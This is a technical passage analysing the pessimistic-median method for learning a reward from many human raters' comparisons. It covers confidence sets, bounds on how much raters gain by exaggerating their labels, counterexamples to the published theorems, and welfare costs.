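The learner first fits a separate weight vector θ̂ᵢ to each rater's n labels by maximum likelihood. Unlike pooled fitting, this allows for differences between raters, who vary in expertise, attention, values and consistency, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It doesn't fully separate the effects of these differences, because an inattentive rater's labels look like those of a careful rater with weak preferences, and both get estimates near zero. The fit also needs the limit B on the length of the weight vector. If a rater picks the more direct response in every pair, a larger weight on directness always makes the labels more probable, so without a limit the estimate would be infinite.

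Next, the learner draws a confidence set around each estimate. Let xⱼ be the difference between the two feature vectors in the rater's j-th pair, and let Σᵢ be the average of xⱼxⱼᵀ over the n pairs. The set is

Cᵢ = {θ : ‖θ − θ̂ᵢ‖_Σᵢ ≤ f}, where ‖v‖_Σ = √(vᵀΣv)

The radius f is of order √((d + log(k/δ))/n), so that with probability at least 1 − δ, all k sets contain the weights their raters used to label the pairs. Each set is an ellipsoid, longest in the directions that the pairs tested least. Suppose 98 of 100 pairs differ by 1 in directness only, and the other two differ by 1 in caveats only. The set then extends 1.01f on either side of the estimated weight on directness, but 7.1f on either side of the estimated weight on caveats.

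The third step forms every median that these sets allow. The learner considers each way of choosing one weight vector from every rater's set and takes the coordinate-wise median of the choice:

M = {med(θ₁, …, θₖ) : θᵢ ∈ Cᵢ for every i}

Finally, it scores each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians and deploys the policy with the highest score:

π̂ = the π that maximises min over μ ∈ M of ⟨μ, z(π)⟩

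As before, z(π) is the average feature vector that policy π produces. The score is a proxy for welfare that uses the median of the raters' weights instead of their average.

### What pessimism protects against

The cautious last step comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy from data collected beforehand. Zhu and colleagues applied it to learning from comparisons. Suppose the learner estimates the reward of one response at 0.5, give or take 0.1, and the reward of a rarely compared response at 0.7, give or take 0.6. A learner that uses only the estimates picks the second. A pessimistic learner compares the lower ends, 0.4 and 0.1, and picks the first. Pessimism matters most when there are many rarely compared responses, since the one with the highest estimate probably ranks first because of a chance error. Zhu and colleagues connect this with Gao and colleagues'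 2022 observation that the true reward first rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a learned reward.

For a single rater, a short calculation gives the guarantee. Let P(π) be the lowest reward that policy π could have under any weights in the rater's confidence set. If the set contains the true weights,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − P(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − P(π*) ≤ 2f · ‖z(π*)‖_Σ⁻¹

The first step holds because P never exceeds the true reward, and the second because π̂ maximises P. The third uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that any two points of the set are at most 2f apart. The last factor is the coverage coefficient of the best policy, which is large if the pairs give little information about that policy's reward. Poor coverage of other policies does not affect the bound, because it already lowers their value of P.

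Language-model developers use milder versions of the same idea. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for diverging from a reference model can serve as a form of pessimism. When several reward models disagree about a response, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives a single adjusted reward from the size β of that penalty:

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

The expectation is over the rewards r that are possible under the models. The formula gives the mean when β is very large and the worst case as β approaches zero. Suppose two models score the first response above at 0.4 and 0.6, and the second at 0.1 and 1.3. With β = 0.5, the adjusted rewards are 0.49 and 0.40, so the first response ranks higher despite its lower mean. The pessimistic median applies the worst case to the median of many raters' weights.

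### One feature and three raters

An example with one feature shows how caution gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose the policy can set the feature's average level z anywhere from −1 to 1, and three raters' estimated weights are −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, each with an error of up to 0.2.

| | Lower end | Estimate | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Rater 2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
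| Rater 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Median | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The possible medians run from −0.1 to 0.3. A positive z would cause a loss if the median were −0.1, and a negative z would cause a loss if it were 0.3, so the learner sets z = 0 and rater 2, whose true weight is 0.1, gets nothing. If rater 2 instead labels as a person with weight 0.4 would, and the estimate comes out at 0.4, that rater's interval becomes 0.2 to 0.6. The possible medians then also run from 0.2 to 0.6. Since they are all positive, the learner sets z = 1, and rater 2 gains 0.1.

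The other two raters have no such opportunity, because their intervals already lie on one side of zero and a stronger claim in the same direction would not change the sign of either median. More generally, a rater who likes the feature can gain by exaggerating only if their honest interval includes zero. If that interval extends r on either side of its center and also contains the true weight, the true weight is at most 2r. Exaggerating can raise the level only from 0 to 1, so the rater gains at most 2r, which is 0.4 here.

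Taking the median of the estimates without caution would have set z = 1 from the start. Rater 2 would still have had some reason to exaggerate, because their estimate might come out negative by chance and exaggerating makes that less likely. Suppose the error in rater 2's estimate is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, so that the interval of ±0.2 covers about 95% of errors, and the other two raters' estimates stay fixed.

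| Learner | Rater 2's expected reward, honest | Reporting 0.6 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the estimates | 0.068 | 0.100 | 0.032 |
| Pessimistic median | 0.016 | 0.100 | 0.084 |

Noise alone gives raters an incentive to exaggerate, and pessimism more than doubles that incentive here. The cautious learner treats a rater's weight as positive only when the evidence for it is strong, and a rater with a mild preference usually can't provide that evidence by answering honestly.

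The cautious choice also depends on where zero sits on the feature's scale. If the developer measures the feature from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1, the labels stay the same, but level 0 becomes the lowest available level instead of the middle one. Rater 2, who likes the feature, then gets its lowest level by labelling honestly and its highest by telling the lie, a gain of 0.2. A natural remedy is to place zero at the reference model's average level, so that the learner falls back on existing behaviour when it is unsure.

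### The bound on the gain

Kleine Buening and colleagues state a general bound as their Theorem 4.1. Under the box condition, whatever data the other raters supply, with probability at least 1 − δ the most that rater i can gain by misreporting is

gain ≤ constant · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where κᵢ = max over all π of ‖z(π)‖_Σᵢ⁻¹

Ignoring logarithms, this is the κ√(d/n) that they quote as the learner's degree of strategyproofness. The bound depends only logarithmically on the number of raters. Because strategyproofness is defined in terms of expected reward, the bound must also account for the rare cases in which a confidence set misses the truth. Those cases add at most δ times the full range of rewards. Choosing δ = 1/n keeps this addition small and adds only another logarithm to the bound.

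The coefficient κᵢ measures how well rater i's pairs cover every policy, whereas the single-rater guarantee needed coverage of only the best policy. Suppose that in 99 of 100 pairs, one response is more direct than the other by 1 and also has more caveats by 1. In the remaining pair, the more direct response has fewer caveats by 1. A policy that sets both features to 1 has a coverage coefficient of about 1, because nearly every pair tested that combination. A policy with maximum directness and minimum caveats has a coefficient of 10, because only one pair tested that combination. If the first policy is best, the single-rater loss depends on its coefficient of about 1, while the bound on what a rater can gain by lying still depends on the 10.

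The proof uses uniform coverage because the other raters' data can be anything. When rater i is honest, their reports might make the learner choose any policy in the box, so the proof has to allow for the worst-covered one. Rater i cannot change κᵢ by lying, since κᵢ depends on the pairs and not on the labels, but the developer can reduce it by choosing better pairs. With 50 pairs of each kind in the example, κᵢ falls from 10 to 1.4.

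More features make uniform coverage harder. The box contains a policy whose average feature vector is (1, …, 1), which has length √d, so some responses must have feature vectors at least that long. If none is longer, κᵢ cannot be smaller than √d/2, however well the developer chooses the pairs. The bound then grows at least in proportion to d.

### The three cases of the proof

The proof adds uncertainty one step at a time. In the first case, the learner is given every rater's reported weights, so each confidence set is a single point. The method then reduces to the ordinary median learner, which is exactly strategyproof under the box condition.

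In the second case, the learner knows rater i's weights exactly but has to estimate everyone else's. With one feature, pessimism about the others gives rater i no new reason to exaggerate. The lower end of the range of medians is the median of the raters' lower ends, and the upper end is the median of their upper ends. A rater with a known positive weight contributes a positive number to both. Since the sign of a median depends only on how many of the numbers are positive, claiming a larger weight doesn't change what the learner does. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this reasoning to each feature separately and conclude that honesty is still exactly optimal.

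The third case is the real one, where the learner has to estimate rater i's weights too. Honest labels no longer communicate the sign of a weight for certain, as rater 2's did not. The proof compares two policies: π̂(θᵢ), which the learner would deploy if it knew rater i's true weights, and π̂(Cᵢ), which it deploys after estimating them from honest labels. By the second case, no lie can do better for rater i than π̂(θᵢ). The gain from lying is therefore at most the difference between the two, which the proof bounds with the same tools as the single-rater guarantee:

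Jᵢ(π̂(θᵢ)) − Jᵢ(π̂(Cᵢ)) ≤ 2f · ‖z(π̂(θᵢ))‖_Σᵢ⁻¹ ≤ 2f · κᵢ

According to this argument, exact truthfulness fails only because a rater cannot tell the learner their weights directly. This is correct with one feature. With two or more, the second case already fails, because the box condition makes the available feature levels independent, but not the learner's uncertainty about different features.

### A lie that pays on another feature

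This example has two features, directness and caveats, each with a level between −1 and 1. Rater 1's true weights are (0.005, 1), so this rater wants many caveats and barely cares about directness. Rater 2's true weights are (−1, −1). The learner knows both raters' weights exactly. It estimates rater 3's weights at (0.1, 0.1), with a disc of radius 0.13 around that point as the confidence set.

If rater 1 is honest, the possible medians include

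(−0.03, 0.1), (0.005, −0.03) and (0.005, 0.1)

The first two medians come from the leftmost and lowest points of rater 3's disc, and the third from its centre. Every policy other than (0, 0) has a negative reward under at least one of these medians, so the learner deploys (0, 0) and rater 1 gets zero reward.

Now suppose rater 1 reports (1, 1). Rater 1 is then above rater 3 on both features, and rater 2 is below, so the set of medians is exactly rater 3's disc. Some points in the disc are negative on one feature, but none are negative on both. A policy that sets both features to 1 has the highest worst-case score, 0.2 − 0.13√2, or about 0.016. The learner therefore deploys it, and rater 1's true reward rises from 0 to 1.005.

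Rater 1 exaggerates their weight on directness and gains on caveats. With honest labels, the median on directness can never exceed 0.005, so directness can offset almost none of a possible loss on caveats. The false report lets rater 3's full weight on directness count. If rater 3 slightly dislikes caveats, they must like directness enough to make up for it, so the learner can safely raise both.

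Raters can still gain from this kind of lie when there are more comparisons. If rater 3's estimate, the radius of the disc and rater 1's weight on directness are all a hundred times smaller, the same lie still gains about 1. Noise in rater 1's own estimate does not improve the outcome of honest reporting either, because any confidence set that contains the true weights allows at least the three medians above. The bound κ√(d/n) approaches zero as n grows, but the largest gain over all possible data from the other raters does not. Theorem 4.1 therefore fails for ellipsoidal confidence sets when there are two or more features.

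The third case of the proof has a related weakness. It assumes that π̂(Cᵢ) gives rater i a worst-case reward at least as high as π̂(θᵢ) does. This need not be true, because the learner maximises the worst-case median, not rater i's worst-case reward. The assumption holds when the learner's choice on one feature doesn't depend on the others.

A small change to the algorithm restores that independence. The learner can replace each ellipsoid with the smallest box that contains it, which amounts to giving every rater a separate interval for each feature. The half-width of rater i's interval for feature j is

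rᵢⱼ = f · √((Σᵢ⁻¹)ⱼⱼ)

The one-feature argument then applies to every feature by itself. When the learner knows a rater's own weights exactly, lying gains that rater nothing. When it has to estimate them, the gain is at most

2 Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ≤ 2√d · κᵢ · f

This is about √d times worse than the published bound, but it still approaches zero as comparisons accumulate. The boxes also simplify the computation, because the learner needs only two medians for each feature. In the example, rater 3's interval is −0.03 to 0.23 on both features, so the learner deploys (0, 0) whatever positive weights rater 1 reports.

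The drawback is that the learner is more cautious and gives up the policy (1, 1), which rater 3's estimate supported. A developer could instead drop pessimism and use the median of the estimates. That learner also treats the features separately. If errors are normally distributed, a rater's gain on a feature is at most 0.34 times the standard error of their estimate. For a pessimistic learner whose intervals extend two standard errors either way, the maximum is about 1.05 times the standard error. But the median of the estimates does not protect against features that the comparisons cover poorly.

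The original algorithm is also safe in many cases. If every other rater's confidence set shows whether that rater likes or dislikes each feature, rater i can gain by lying only on features where the sign of their own weight is in doubt, and by at most 4rᵢⱼ on each. The damaging lie works only when there is someone like rater 3, whose weights on several features are too close to zero for the learner to determine their signs. Rater 1 would also have to know roughly where rater 3's estimate is.

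### If the other raters are honest

A developer may be content with a weaker promise, that honesty is a rater's best choice as long as everybody else is honest. Honest labelling is then an equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy. Kleine Buening and colleagues remark that uniform coverage is unnecessary in this case. With the other raters' behaviour fixed, the proof no longer has to consider every policy their reports might produce. It needs only the coverage of the policy π̂ that the learner deploys when all are honest:

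‖z(π̂)‖_Σᵢ⁻¹ ≤ κᵢ

In the example with 99 similar pairs, if honest labels lead to high levels of both features, the coefficient is 1 instead of 10. The developer no longer needs to ask raters about combinations that the final policy avoids.

This version also avoids the worst of the problem with ellipsoids. As honest labels accumulate, each confidence set shrinks around a fixed weight vector. If no rater has a weight of exactly zero on any feature, the sign of every weight eventually becomes clear. The learner then sets every feature to the level it would choose if it knew the weights, and no rater can gain by deviating. The number of comparisons needed depends on the smallest weights, so a group with many nearly indifferent raters would need far more than a group with strong opinions.

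A rater who suspects that others are exaggerating cannot rely on this weaker promise, and the suspicion alone may lead them to exaggerate too.

### Conversations and other multi-step tasks

Raters sometimes compare whole conversations instead of single responses. Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the method to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the situation the system faces next. A rater sees two sequences of H steps that start from the same point and marks the better one. The probability of choosing a sequence depends on its total reward, so xⱼ is now the difference between the two sequences' feature totals.

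The rest of the algorithm stays the same, but z(π) becomes the average feature vector over all the steps that policy π would take. The box condition applies to these averages, and the coverage coefficient is again the maximum over all policies. The bound has the same form as before, and its proof has the same weakness as the single-step proof. Since a total over H steps is H times the average, the constant must also include a factor of H. Computing the averages requires knowing how each policy would change later situations. For a chatbot, that means predicting how users would reply to it.

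Longer tasks also affect a constant that the bound √(d/n) hides. The estimation error for each rater is proportional to 1/γ, where

1/γ = 2 + exp(−HLB) + exp(HLB)

L and B are again the limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, so LB is the largest reward a single step can have. For one step, the constant is about 5 with LB = 1, 150 with LB = 5, and about 22,000 with LB = 10. It also reaches 22,000 for a ten-step conversation with LB = 1. These figures are too low for the worst case, because one sequence may be worth HLB and the other −HLB, and the gap of 2HLB should then replace HLB in the formula.

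The exponential arises because γ is the variance of a label when the two rewards differ by HLB. A rater facing such a gap picks the same response almost every time, so the labels contain little information about the size of the gap. They do show its direction, which is all the learner needs from each rater under the box condition. For example, a rater with weight 5 on a single feature who compares 100 pairs that differ by 1 in that feature picks the preferred response 99.3% of the time, so the direction of their preference is clear. Yet with B = 5 and L = 1, the theoretical radius is about 15 before an unspecified constant, so the interval easily includes zero and the learner treats the rater as undecided.

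Kleine Buening and colleagues present the algorithm with a radius of √((d + log(k/δ))/n), which omits γ. A developer who used this radius unchanged would get narrower intervals and give raters less reason to exaggerate, but the theory would no longer guarantee that the intervals contain the raters' true weights.

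## What does the pessimistic median cost in raters, comparisons and welfare?

Limiting what raters can gain by lying doesn't guarantee a good policy, since a learner that ignored every label would also give nobody a reason to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore also bound the welfare that the pessimistic median loses. Under their Theorem 4.2, if all raters label honestly, then with probability at least 1 − δ

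SubOpt(π̂) ≤ c₁ √(d log(k/δ)/k) + c₂ k √((d + log(k/δ))/n) · maxᵢ ‖z(π*)‖_Σᵢ⁻¹

The constants c₁ and c₂ are unspecified. The last factor is the best policy's coverage coefficient for the rater whose pairs cover that policy worst. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is √(d/k) plus k√(d/n) times the coverage coefficient.

### Where the two terms come from

Let θ̄ be the mean of the raters' true weights and m their coordinate-wise median. The learner scores each policy by its reward under the least favourable median in the set M. If every confidence set contains its rater's true weights, M contains m, so the score of π̂ is no higher than ⟨m, z(π̂)⟩. It is also at least as high as the score of π*, because π̂ has the highest score of all. Combining the two facts gives

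SubOpt(π̂) ≤ ⟨θ̄ − m, z(π*) − z(π̂)⟩ + max over μ ∈ M of ⟨m − μ, z(π*)⟩

The first part is the welfare lost by maximising the median reward when welfare depends on the mean. It would remain even if the learner knew everybody's weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median approaches the mean as raters are added, which gives √(d/k). The second part is the welfare lost by estimating weights from noisy labels, which gives k√(d/n).

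Suppose there are ten features, and the constants, logarithms and coverage all equal 1. The first term is then √(10/k), so the developer needs 1,000 raters to bring it down to 0.1. With that many raters, the second term is 1,000 · √(10/n), which falls to 0.1 only when each rater makes n = 1 billion comparisons, or a trillion in total. Halving both targets would multiply the comparisons per rater by 64.

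These figures come from an upper bound, so they show how much data would be enough, not how much is necessary. Oddly, the bound's second term grows with every rater added if the number of comparisons per rater is fixed. With 100 comparisons each, the bound is lowest with three raters.

Kleine Buening and colleagues remark that no learner can guarantee a loss below the order of √(d/n). They give no proof, but refer to a construction by Zhu and colleagues for a single rater. With the constant again set to 1, a loss of 0.1 would require 1,000 comparisons per rater, a millionth of the earlier figure. The √(d/n) limit is probably too high when there are many raters. If all k raters share one reward function, a learner can pool their kn comparisons and achieve a loss of order √(d/(kn)).

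### Does the loss really grow k-fold?

The factor k arises because the proof compares the true median m with another median μ in M by replacing the raters' true weights with less favourable ones, one rater at a time. Each replacement moves the median by no more than the change in that rater's weights, and the proof adds up the k changes.

If no rater's weight on a feature changes by more than r, the median weight changes by at most r, however many raters there are. This is because raising every rater's weight by r would raise the median by exactly r.

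Recall that rᵢⱼ is the half-width of the interval that rater i's confidence set allows for feature j. The true weight and the unfavourable one both lie in that interval, so they differ by at most 2rᵢⱼ. When feature levels run from −1 to 1, the price of estimation is therefore at most

2 Σⱼ maxᵢ rᵢⱼ

If all raters compare the same pairs, this is at most 2√d · κ · f, where f is the radius of the confidence sets and κ is the uniform coverage coefficient. So √d replaces k, which now appears only in the logarithm inside f. If the raters compare different pairs, the factor can rise from √d to d, because the rater with the widest interval may differ from feature to feature.

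With √d in place of k, the ten-feature example requires 10,000 comparisons per rater instead of a billion. If no feature vector is longer than the corners of the box, κ is at least √10/2, which raises the figure to 25,000.

Estimation error adds no welfare loss once every interval is narrow enough. If each feature's true median weight is further from zero than 2rᵢⱼ for every rater i, all the medians in M have the same signs as m, and the learner deploys the same policy as it would with the true weights.

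The learner is still more cautious than it needs to be, because it guards against all raters' estimates being wrong in the same direction. Suppose 1,001 raters share the same positive weight on a single feature, equal to one standard error of each rater's estimate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the median of the estimates typically misses the true weight by about 4% of a standard error, so its sign is practically certain. But if the learner's intervals extend two standard errors either way, its range for the median runs from −1 to 3 standard errors, and adding more raters doesn't narrow it. The learner therefore sets the feature to zero, and the raters lose all the reward they would have had at level 1.

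### Comparisons must cover every feature

The published bound depends only on how well the pairs cover the best policy, while the direct argument requires coverage of every feature. This difference doesn't matter if the features vary independently across the pairs, because every policy at a corner of the box then has the same coverage coefficient. If the features are correlated, the published proof has a gap. A confidence set may rule out a large error in the combined weight on several features while allowing large errors in the individual weights that cancel. The median can take each feature's weight from a different rater, and the errors then no longer cancel.

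In one example, three raters all put the same weight w > 0 on each of three features. The best policy sets all three features to 1, for a reward of 3w. Each rater compares 100 pairs. In 97 pairs, one response is higher by 1 on all three features. In the other three, one response is higher by 1 on one feature and lower by 1 on another, with a different two features each time. The best policy's coverage coefficient is about 1. Assume the estimates happen to be exactly right.

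Rater 1's confidence set allows weights that are 2.3f too low on the first two features, provided they are 4.6f too high on the third. The other two raters' sets allow the same pattern with the high weight on a different feature.

| Error allowed | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | −2.3f | −2.3f | +4.6f |
| Rater 2 | −2.3f | +4.6f | −2.3f |
| Rater 3 | +4.6f | −2.3f | −2.3f |
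| Median | −2.3f | −2.3f | −2.3f |

No single rater's set contains weights that are 2.3f too low on all three features, but M contains such a median. If w = 2f, the learner can't rule out that the median rater dislikes all three features. Every policy except the one with all levels at zero has a negative reward under some median in M, so the learner sets all levels to zero and loses 6f.

Kleine Buening and colleagues state a separate bound for raters with identical rewards, which drops the √(d/k) term and here equals a constant times 3f. In general, no constant is large enough for this bound to cover the loss. If the three unusual pairs are rarer, the same construction produces a loss that is an arbitrarily large multiple of f, while the bound barely changes. So the developer needs pairs that separate the features, even if the best policy raises them all together.

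### The median need not approach the mean

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the learner converges to the best policy as the number of raters and samples increases, and they repeat the claim in the abstract of the published conference version. This convergence depends on the median approaching the mean, which doesn't happen when a population's weights are skewed.

Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it a weight of −1. The median weight is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34. Welfare is highest, at 0.34, when the feature's level is −1. The median learner chooses +1, which gives the lowest possible welfare, −0.34. The loss is therefore 0.68, however many raters and comparisons the learner has.

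Adding raters makes this outcome more certain. If the developer draws raters at random from the population, the median is positive 75% of the time with 11 raters, 98% of the time with 101, and almost always with 1,001.

The error is in a lemma about weights drawn independently from a distribution without heavy tails. The median can exceed the population mean by t only if at least half of the raters have weights that far above the mean. The proof relies on this being unlikely, but in the example 60% of the population lies 0.44 above the mean. Thin tails limit how many raters have extreme weights, but a majority can still lie above the mean.

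Most of the problem disappears if the weights on a feature are distributed symmetrically around a positive mean v. The share of raters with weights below zero then equals the share with weights above 2v, so the raters who like the feature outnumber those who dislike it by the share with weights between 0 and 2v. If that share is positive, the median has the right sign given enough raters. For example, if weights are normally distributed with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, about 54% of the population likes the feature, and the median of 1,000 raters has the wrong sign less than 1% of the time.

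But symmetry alone doesn't guarantee convergence. If half the population has weight −0.9 and half has weight 1.1, the distribution is symmetric around 0.1, but nobody is near the centre. The median of an odd number of raters is negative half the time, and the learner then loses about 0.2. For convergence, it is enough that, on every feature, more than half of the population has a weight with the same sign as the mean. For the published rate of √(d/k) to hold even when means are close to zero, the weights should be symmetric around their mean, with a reasonable share of raters near it.

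Kleine Buening and colleagues assume only that the raters' weight vectors are "sampled" from those of length at most B. If this means uniform sampling, the weights are symmetric and the lemma holds. But the average weight on every feature then approaches zero as raters are added, so all policies have nearly the same welfare. A learner that ignored the labels would also have a loss of order √(d/k).

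If the weights are skewed, we can still bound the loss by how much raters disagree. The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean. When the two have opposite signs, the mean is within one standard deviation of zero, so the loss on that feature is at most two standard deviations. Adding more raters doesn't shrink this bound, but it is small for features on which people largely agree.

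### Raters who exaggerate

The pessimistic median gives some raters a reason to exaggerate, so its welfare guarantee should not depend on raters being honest. Proposition 4.3 extends the bound of Theorem 4.2 to raters who follow any weakly dominant strategy. The argument is that such a rater never reverses the sign of a weight and at most overstates its size, which makes it easier for the learner to identify the sign of the median.

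The earlier example has one feature and estimated weights of −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. If those estimates are correct, the learner is too cautious, and rater 2's exaggeration corrects this by raising the level from 0 to 1, which raises average welfare from 0 to 0.1.

However, exaggeration helps the learner follow the median, which does not always improve welfare. If rater 1's weight is changed to −0.9, the mean becomes −0.07 while the median remains 0.1. Honest labels still give a level of 0 and welfare of 0. Rater 2's exaggeration still raises the level to 1, but welfare now falls to −0.07. The proof's claim that exaggeration cannot increase suboptimality therefore requires the mean and the median to have the same sign.

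Kleine Buening and colleagues also say that weakly dominant strategies exist, but their proof only describes what such a strategy would look like. With several features, the limit B on the length of the weight vector makes it doubtful that such strategies exist, as it does for a learner that averages weights.

### Better truthful estimates of a mean

If skewed weights cause the loss, a developer might look for a truthful rule that estimates the mean better than the median does. *Truthful Univariate Estimators* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2016) studies this question for a single number. Each person has a value drawn from an unknown distribution and wants the estimate to be as close to it as possible. The truthful estimators that treat people alike and stay within the range of the reports are Moulin's medians with fixed ballots.

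For normally distributed values, the ordinary median is a little less accurate than the mean. Its mean squared error is about π/2 times as large, so it needs about 57% more people for the same accuracy. With an even number of people, the developer can include one fixed number among the values before taking the median. For every symmetric distribution, this is at least as accurate as always taking the lower or the upper middle value, whatever number the developer chooses.

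For skewed distributions, the fixed ballots matter much more. Suppose all values lie between 0 and 1. If almost half of a large population has value 0 and the rest has value 1, the mean is about 1/2 but the median is 1, so the median's squared error is about 1/4. If the fixed ballots are instead spread evenly from 0 to 1 and people's values are spread continuously, the estimate is the number x for which the share of people above x equals x. The same ballots give an estimate close to 1/2 in the example above. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that this rule's worst squared error in a large population is 1/16 and that no truthful estimator of this kind does better.

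But using this estimator for the weights wouldn't change the policy. Suppose there are k raters, with k odd, and k − 1 fixed ballots, half of them positive and half negative. The median of all 2k − 1 numbers is positive if at least k of them are. Since (k − 1)/2 of the ballots are positive, this requires positive numbers from at least (k + 1)/2 raters, a simple majority. Under the box condition, the learner uses only the sign of each estimate, so it deploys the same policy as before. In the skewed example, evenly spaced ballots from −1 to 1 also leave the estimate at 0.1.

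The fixed ballots do help if the learner applies them to the feature levels that raters want instead of to their weights. Evenly spaced ballots then produce the same level that random dictatorship produces on average, which is the share of raters who like the feature minus the share who dislike it. In the skewed example that level is 0.2, which reduces the loss from 0.68 to 0.41.

More generally, suppose the weights on a feature lie between −B and B, and a share s of raters likes the feature while the mean weight is negative. The mean is at most B(1 − s) below zero, and the level 2s − 1 is 2s above the best level, −1. The loss is therefore at most 2Bs(1 − s), which never exceeds B/2, whereas the ordinary median can lose almost B. By the earlier argument with two equal camps, no strategyproof learner can guarantee a loss below B/2, even with exact reported weights. But this rule, like random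 dictatorship on pairs of responses, loses welfare when raters care equally.

A developer who knows something about the population in advance can do better by changing the majority required. If supporters of a feature typically have weight 0.1 and opponents −1, the mean is positive only when more than 91% are supporters. A rule that raises the feature only above that threshold is still strategyproof under the box condition and loses no welfare in the skewed example. *Strategyproof Mean Estimation from Multiple-Choice Questions* (Kahng, Kehne and Procaccia, 2020) reports experiments on a related problem in which knowing the distribution of people's values gives a significant advantage. But if the developer is wrong and everybody has a weight of 1 or −1, the 91% threshold would block a feature that 80% of raters want, a welfare loss of 1.2.

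### What existing data imply

Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, and nobody appears to have published a test of the pessimistic median since. The datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues used to measure the loss from random dictatorship show how many raters and comparisons researchers can realistically collect. The table gives the bounds for datasets of those sizes, with B, coverage, constants and logarithms set to 1. If feature levels range from −1 to 1, no policy can lose more than 2√d.

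| Choices | √(d/k), raters | k√(d/n), published | √d · √(d/n), direct argument | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.25 | 7.9 | 0.23 | 4.5 |
| Language-model responses | 0.08 | 1,220 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| Food distribution | 0.61 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 5.3 |
| Trolley problems | 0.32 | 108 | 2.4 | 8.9 |

In all four cases, the published estimation term exceeds the largest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing. The direct argument gives a useful figure for kidney allocation, where each person made 480 comparisons about five features. For language-model responses, there are plenty of annotators, but 57 comparisons each are too few to estimate 15 weights separately. A developer using this learner on a fixed budget should therefore ask fewer raters for more comparisons each, provided those raters still represent the population.

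Pooled learning avoids this problem because it fits only one weight vector to everyone's labels. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under the conditions described earlier, pooled learning gets closer to exact random dictatorship as raters become more decisive. The difference between the two in average feature levels is at most a constant times the weighted average of e^(−g) over raters, where g is the smallest reward gap a rater has on any query the model will face. The value of e^(−g) is about 0.14 for a gap of 2 and 0.007 for a gap of 5. For the pessimistic median, larger gaps weaken the theoretical guarantee instead.

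*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) also relaxes exact strategyproofness. It considers groups that each want to maximise the probability of their own favourite response. Under its learner, each group does best to rank its true favourite first, but may still gain by misreporting the rest of its ranking. The paper bounds that gain in equilibrium and leaves a tighter bound to future research.

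## What do approximate and large-population strategyproofness promise?

A developer relying on a guarantee that raters gain little by lying needs to know what it assumes about the other raters' reports. The pessimistic median's guarantee is meant to hold whatever the others report, and it tightens as each rater makes more comparisons, but not as more raters are added. The bound in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* applies in equilibrium, when every group is already responding as well as it can to the others. The table compares the main versions of this guarantee.

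| Promise | When the gain is small | What a rater must believe about the others | What the designer must know to compute the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-strategyproofness | Always | Nothing | How far one report can change the outcome |
| Small expected gain under any belief | On average over the others' reports | Their reports are independent draws from one distribution | The number of raters |
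| Honesty as an approximate equilibrium | On average, if the others are honest | They are honest, and their true weights follow a known distribution | The distributions that raters believe in |
| Strategyproofness in the large | On average, once the population is large enough | Their reports are independent draws from one distribution | That distribution |

### One lie, four answers

The learner in the earlier example averages the raters' reported weights on one feature, which must lie between −1 and 1, and sets the feature's level to +1 or −1 according to the sign of the average. One rater has a true weight of 0.2 and considers reporting 1.

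The lie changes the level only if the other reports add up to between −1 and −0.2. The level then switches from −1 to +1, and the rater's reward rises from −0.2 to 0.2, a gain of 0.4. If 1,000 other raters each report −0.0005, their total is −0.5 and the lie works. A million others could produce the same total with smaller reports. So the learner is not ε-strategyproof for any ε below 0.4, however many raters it has.

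Now suppose the rater expects the 1,000 other reports to be independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Their total has mean 0 and standard deviation √(1,000/3), or about 18. It falls in the critical range with probability

0.8 / (18.3 · √(2π)) ≈ 0.0175

The expected gain is 0.4 times this, or about 0.007. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of raters, so the gain is inversely proportional to that square root.

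The next table adds two more beliefs about the other raters' reports. In one, the reports are uniform between −0.8 and 1, so their mean is 0.1. In the other, they spread as widely as in the first case around a mean the rater doesn't know. The rater's guess for that mean is 0, with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Other raters | Worst case | Mean 0 | Mean 0.1 | Mean unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.059 |
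| 100 | 0.4 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.007 | below 0.00000001 | 0.0013 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.0007 | practically 0 | 0.000013 |

If the mean is clearly positive, the rater gets the outcome they want on the feature without lying. If the rater is unsure of the mean, the gain from lying eventually falls in inverse proportion to the number of raters, because the total is less likely to be near zero in a larger population.

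That last belief makes the others' reports correlated, since a higher mean would raise all of them. In *Strategyproof Voting under Correlated Beliefs*, Halpern, Li and Procaccia consider this kind of belief quite reasonable. They report that no reasonable voting rule is exactly strategyproof, even for voters who believe that the other rankings are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

### A bound for every independent belief

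A designer rarely knows what raters believe, so *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives* (Carroll, 2013) measures a voting rule by its susceptibility. This is the largest expected gain any voter could get from lying, under any belief that treats the other votes as independent, when rewards range from 0 to 1.

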